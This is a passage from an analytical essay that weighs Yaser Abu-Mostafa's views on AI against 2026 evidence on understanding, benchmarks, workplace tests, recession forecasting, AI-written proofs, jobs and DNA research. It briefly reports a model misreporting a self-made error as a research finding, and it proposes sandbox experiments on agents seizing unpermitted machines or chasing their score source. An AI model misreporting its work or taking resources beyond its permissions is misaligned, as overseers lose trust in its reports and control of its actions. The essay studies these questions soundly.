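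A table couldn't work for long passages. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word openings, so almost every long passage is new and no table could cover them. Suppose that in a story Ana puts a key in a blue box, later moves it to her coat pocket, and at the end "takes the key out of her..." A model has to keep track of the key to give "pocket" a high probability for the right reason. Hinton's own example is a question followed by its answer. A system that doesn't understand the question won't be very good at predicting the answer, so training it to predict forces it to understand.

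I think "forces" is too strong. The argument works best for perfect prediction, and real models are imperfect. A model could keep track of the key in some stories and in others rely on the fact that keys are often in pockets. Hinton gives a good reason to expect understanding of some kind, but we need experiments to find out how much a particular model has.

He also doesn't claim that the models learn as people do. He calls that "a huge open question," and gives a reason to suspect a difference. A person lives for about two billion seconds and has around a hundred trillion connections in the brain. The largest language models, he says, have about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples. The brain therefore has far more connections than the models but much less experience to learn from. So one can agree with Hinton that language models understand and with Abu-Mostafa that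 their intelligence isn't human-like.

Hinton's account also complicates "it learns what you teach it." The chess program AlphaZero produces its own examples by playing against itself, much like the tic-tac-toe program in Abu-Mostafa's 2012 article. Hinton expects language models to overcome a shortage of data similarly, by reasoning through their own beliefs and fixing the inconsistencies.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, took the opposite view of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). He wrote that it had given us machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence." Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark in *QOTD*, a TechRadar column, in November 2026, but it seems to come from *The Book of Why*, which Pearl published with Dana Mackenzie in 2018, well before ChatGPT.

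Pearl objects that finding patterns in data doesn't provide a model of how the world works. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down won't cause any. A system trained only on barometer readings and weather records can't distinguish predicting rain from causing it, however much data it has. This is a limit on learning from passive observation, and it fits Abu-Mostafa's rule that machine learning gets its information from the data. It is less clearly a limit on current systems, because their training text includes physics books that explain barometers, and an agent can act and observe the results. Applying Pearl's objection to them therefore requires a further argument.

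Mitchell takes a position between the two. She describes AI as an "alien" kind of intelligence that learns and reasons very differently from people, even though it is trained on human material. When an AI system solved an old geometry problem by joining two areas of mathematics, she was willing to call that creative. But it also reminded her of a much older program that produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and needed a person to pick out the interesting ones. She wants to know how many wrong paths the new system took and how it recognized the right one.

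Mitchell's main complaint is about experiments. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and convinced many scientists. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested him when he couldn't see the questioner, and when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans failed both times, because he had been reading people's faces. Mitchell describes a similar case in AI, where a system answered questions about scientific diagrams and still did well when researchers withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave the answers away.

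Such controls can show that a particular success came from a shortcut, but not that every success does, and Mitchell doesn't claim that they do. She recommends varying the questions and studying the failures, and two tests from late 2026 take a similar approach.

### Easy questions and ordinary work

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows some coffee mugs, and the model has to say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers started with questions that were simple to explain, needed no expertise and would make a model look absurd if it got them wrong. At least one of five models also had to have got each question wrong at least once in four tries. They then grouped the questions into families of four close variants.

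The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 86 percent. Small error rates add up over repeated tries, just as they do over the digits of a long answer.

These five models mostly have the ability they need. With four tries, they reached a perfect score on the more forgiving version of the family test. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. That looks more like a problem with perceiving images than a general failure to understand. The results are also hard to generalize to all easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose ones that some model had failed. People make careless mistakes too, so a score below 100 percent isn't by itself a sign of less than human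 intelligence.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to what employers care about. It gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded their work against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

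That doesn't mean the models were 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a key finding about the models it was studying. A competent researcher might make the mistake of setting the limit too low, but reporting the result as a finding is more revealing, because it shows that GPT-6 Astra failed to check where a surprising result came from.

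In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

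These results support Abu-Mostafa's view that humans still contribute something, at least in one demanding workplace. But the test gets harder as models improve. Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, so the remaining tasks were selected partly because models can't yet do them.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test of AI on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, about six times the earlier rate, though the professionals still did better on most projects.

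### What experiments can settle

Researchers could test the claim about resources by putting an agent in a sealed copy of a computer network, with spare machines it has no permission to use, and seeing whether it takes them over. A single success would refute the statement that AI systems lack the capability, but even a hundred failures wouldn't prove it, since a better model might succeed. Researchers could also test for goal-directed behaviour by moving the source of the system's score and watching whether the system goes after it. The claim about designed tasks is testable too, provided that someone first defines what counts as a new task.

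Abu-Mostafa says that "humans are still the intelligent entity" but doesn't define intelligence in his remarks, so no benchmark can confirm or refute the claim. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and answers "almost." His definition deliberately leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. Including them would change the answer for the same model. If the definition instead required a machine to learn from as little experience as a child does, its test scores would hardly matter.

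Even if we agree that consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system, there is no accepted test for whether a model has them. A model trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

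## How far he expected AI to go, and what has happened

Abu-Mostafa has made only a few forecasts, about finance, jobs and genetics, but they are easier to check than his remarks about intelligence. He doesn't seem to have made any new ones in 2025 or 2026. In August 2026, his Caltech home page listed new technical work but no new forecasts. His remark about DNA appeared again in February 2025, but it apparently came from the 2024 interview.

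### Too few crashes to learn from

*Can AI Predict Economic Downturns?*, which Briana Ticehurst wrote for Caltech, presents Abu-Mostafa's views on AI and finance. It is undated, but it mentions a recession model that he and two colleagues described in a December 2018 paper, so it is probably from 2019 or later.

In Caltech's published version of that answer, he said trading systems were useful for weighing expected profit against risk, but not very good at predicting anomalies like the 2008 crash. There have been too few crashes for a model to learn what leads up to them. Recessions are more regular, and he thought enough data to predict them had only just become available.

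Suppose an analyst has records of 1,000 possible warning signs, each present in one year out of five and all unrelated to crashes. The chance that a particular sign was present before all three recorded crashes is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so about eight of the 1,000 will have a perfect record by luck. If a real warning sign also exists, the analyst can't tell it from those eight. With six crashes instead of three, the chance for each sign is 0.2⁶, and there is only about a 6 percent chance that any of the 1,000 has a perfect record.

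James, Abu-Mostafa and Qiao (2019), in *Machine Learning for Recession Prediction and Dynamic Asset Allocation*, used a support vector machine to separate recession months from normal months. This kind of model looks for the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between two kinds of examples, and only the examples nearest the boundary determine its position. The model detected all six American recessions between 1973 and 2018.

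The model's task was to recognize as early as possible that a recession had begun or ended, not to forecast one. James and colleagues call this "nowcasting", although according to Caltech's text, Abu-Mostafa said that the model "predicted recessions". Early recognition is still useful because the official dates come late. The committee that dates American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. When James and colleagues used the model's signals to shift money between stocks and bonds, the average return was 0.85 percentage points a year higher than that of a standard portfolio, with no greater risk of extreme losses. But a recession detector would not have helped in October 1987, when American stocks lost about a fifth of their value in a day and no recession followed.

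Predicting recessions is still hard. *Can machine learning help predict recessions?*, a sceptical article on Risk.net, lists several forecasters' odds of an American recession in 2024, including 15 percent from Goldman Sachs and 69 percent from a New York Federal Reserve model based on interest rates. No recession came, which favours Goldman's forecast, but one year is far too little to show whose method is better.

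Other researchers deal with having few recessions to learn from much as Abu-Mostafa would, by giving the model less freedom. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2025), a working paper from the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, replaces each economic indicator with a yes-or-no variable for whether it is unusually weak. With that change, simple linear models often do about as well on new data as flexible machine learning models. An OECD paper, *Doombot versus other machine learning methods for evaluating recession risks*, uses data from 20 countries and allows only models that have a coherent economic interpretation, a restriction close to what he calls a hint.

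### Ordinary questions and rare ones

In the same answer Abu-Mostafa says he would not take advice on his retirement plan "solely from AI, yet." Since then, AI has become much better at forecasting. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20. Some people are still ahead individually, since four of the ten professionals beat every single bot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. (De Neufville also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

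None of this shows that AI can predict another financial crash like the one in 2008. A forecasting tournament averages over many questions, most of them about things that happen fairly often, and a season without a crash hardly tests anyone's judgement of crashes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a crash at 1 percent a year and another at 3 percent. The probability of ten years without a crash is 90 percent if the first is right and 74 percent if the second is. So a decade without a crash is only very slight evidence for the first forecaster, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three.

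His argument applies best to a model given only prices and economic statistics. A language model is also trained on text about bank runs and borrowed money, so it could detect that banks are in a fragile position without many examples of what happens next. That might help it predict a crash, but people would still need crashes to find out whether its predictions are good.

The profits are harder to dismiss. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting one founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and another whose company said it was beating the stock market by 25 percent. Alexander believes them. Founders whose bots lost everything are less likely to talk about it at a conference, so there is the same selection problem as with the roulette wheels, but the second company's similar success on two prediction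 markets makes luck less likely. A retirement plan also has to last several decades, probably through a crash or two. And as Abu-Mostafa points out, widespread use of AI should in theory make markets harder to beat, so an early advantage may not last. He did not rule out consulting an AI about retirement, and doing so looks more sensible now than when he spoke. He did rule out relying on it alone, and that still seems wise.

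### Learning from a checker

In Daniel's account of their interview, Abu-Mostafa calls data the "lifeblood" of AI. A system that can check its own attempts can produce some of that data itself, so whether human data limits AI depends a great deal on how quickly it can check them. An attempt to prove a theorem can be checked almost at once, but it may take twenty years to learn whether a method of forecasting crashes works.

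Lean is a programming language in which people or machines write proofs that a program can check step by step. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a theorem and one in a thousand is correct. The checker finds the ten correct proofs, and reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to them more likely, so the next 10,000 attempts might contain thirty. Nobody has to show the model a correct proof of that theorem. But if only one attempt in a billion were correct, the checker would almost certainly reject all 10,000 and the model would have nothing to learn from, so it would need easier problems first.

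Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof in this way, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But people wrote the checker and many of the problems, and the underlying language model had learned from human text. Someone also has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong one.

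AI has gone well past olympiad problems. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. This means that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent of a large matrix in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. For a two-by-two matrix with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the permanent is *ad + bc*, and the more familiar determinant is *ad − bc*. The minus signs make shortcuts possible. A 20-by-20 determinant takes a few thousand operations, but writing out the permanent directly requires adding about 2.4 quintillion products. There are faster methods for the permanent, but the theorem rules out any that are nearly as fast as those for determinants.

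The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the proofs seem to combine a difficult kind of compression with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. They don't use Geometric Complexity Theory, a large research programme developed with this question in mind. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese newspaper report that draws on New Scientist. Both proofs have Lean versions. The proofs show that a system that learned from human writing can prove things no human had proved, but we can't tell from them how much of the models' ability came from training against a checker.

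An even better example came a day later, on a question that many experts had gotten wrong. The time needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to some power, and researchers had been trying to find that power since the 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI's AI-written proof shows that it is 9/4. A system that could only repeat the prevailing opinion in its training data would have answered 2.

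In one sense, this can't contradict Abu-Mostafa's rule that machine learning gets its information from the data and doesn't create any, because a proof only draws out what its premises already imply. But proofs still create a great deal of new knowledge in the ordinary sense, because people don't know everything their premises imply. For example, 8,633 is 89 × 97, but most people who read the number don't know that until they do some work, and for a number with 600 digits the work may be more than anyone can manage.

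He had also already worked out a broader form of the rule that is easier to defend. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) treats ordinary examples as one kind of hint, on an equal footing with everything else known about the answer. According to the Caltech page for his group, the theory estimates the "information (data and hints)" that a task requires. A proof checker fits that description well because it contains what people know about valid reasoning and can judge as many attempts as a machine makes. The proofs are therefore consistent with his rule, but they show that the limit it sets is much higher than it seems. It remains a serious limit in subjects where the facts don't follow from axioms, such as predicting next month's exchange rate, which can't be done by reasoning alone.

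### Routine work for machines

In a May 2023 Caltech announcement, Abu-Mostafa described the relationship between people and AI as "collaboration not competition," with people handing over boring routine tasks. Caltech's edited version of his lecture adds that this would free them for creative and strategic work, and that AI's promise lies in augmenting human abilities rather than replacing them. He may have been less relaxed than this suggests, since a viewer's notes on the lecture, *AI: The Good, Bad, and Ugly*, list job displacement among the real concerns.

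Abu-Mostafa was wrong about which tasks AI would take over, or at least his description left out the most impressive ones. Proving VP ≠ VNP is not routine. The same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for a classic problem, connecting all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. Aaronson quotes them saying that AI generated the main ideas "entirely", after which they verified, simplified and clarified the work. This is collaboration, but the roles are nearly the opposite of those Abu-Mostafa described.

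The evidence so far supports him better on whether AI replaces workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centers employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend would suggest. However, most of those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

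The layoff count could be too low or too high. It misses jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. Using its own model, which doesn't depend on company announcements, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. But companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. The monthly figures also vary widely. Another firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, counted a record 38,579 planned cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. Lichtenberg also notes that only a quarter of American workplaces use AI.

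Timing is the bigger problem. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have usually waited for a downturn to make layoffs from automation. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman considers the wave delayed and expects about another year in which firms hire and fire little. If that is right, the count is low partly because there has been no recession, and Abu-Mostafa's forecast hasn't yet had a proper test. Goldman's list of weak job markets already includes marketing and graphic design as well as customer service, so the pressure isn't confined to routine work.

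### The mysteries of DNA

In the interview Daniel published in July 2024, Abu-Mostafa said it would not surprise him if AI solved "all the mysteries about DNA and how it relates." He presumably meant how DNA relates to health and disease. This is his most ambitious forecast. It is also the hardest to check, because he gave no date and didn't say what would count as a solution.

His own arguments about data suggest a reason for caution. Suppose a million places in the human genome vary from person to person, and some of the variations matter only in pairs. That makes about 500 billion possible pairs, but there are only about eight billion people. Even with everybody's DNA and medical records, a model couldn't learn the effect of every pair from the data alone. It would also need experiments, or knowledge of biology that rules out most pairs in advance.

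One recent discovery looked like a step towards his forecast. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for gene editing. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his former team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports Anthropic's response that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations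 and that its biologists can't read them.

The dispute is about credit and independence, and if two groups did find the same system separately, the finding is more believable. More important for Abu-Mostafa's forecast is that in early October nobody knew what the system does, so its function was still a mystery about DNA. The agents had found a pattern in existing data, which is what he has always said machine learning is good at.

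OpenAI's protein work went further, because it included laboratory tests. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026, describes small proteins designed to stick to particular targets, as many drugs must. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialized biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), which compares the success rate with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program. The comparison is only rough because the two rates come from separate experiments.

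Even an 11 percent success rate is useful. If each design independently has that chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. The models did better at the easier task of changing the sequences of existing antibody fragments. In one test, 128 of 182 redesigned versions bound. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, and designing a protein for a known target is different from explaining what a stretch of DNA does. The edited 2023 lecture also contains a more modest prediction, that generative models could help discover new molecular structures. The results fit that prediction much better than they fit his remark about DNA.
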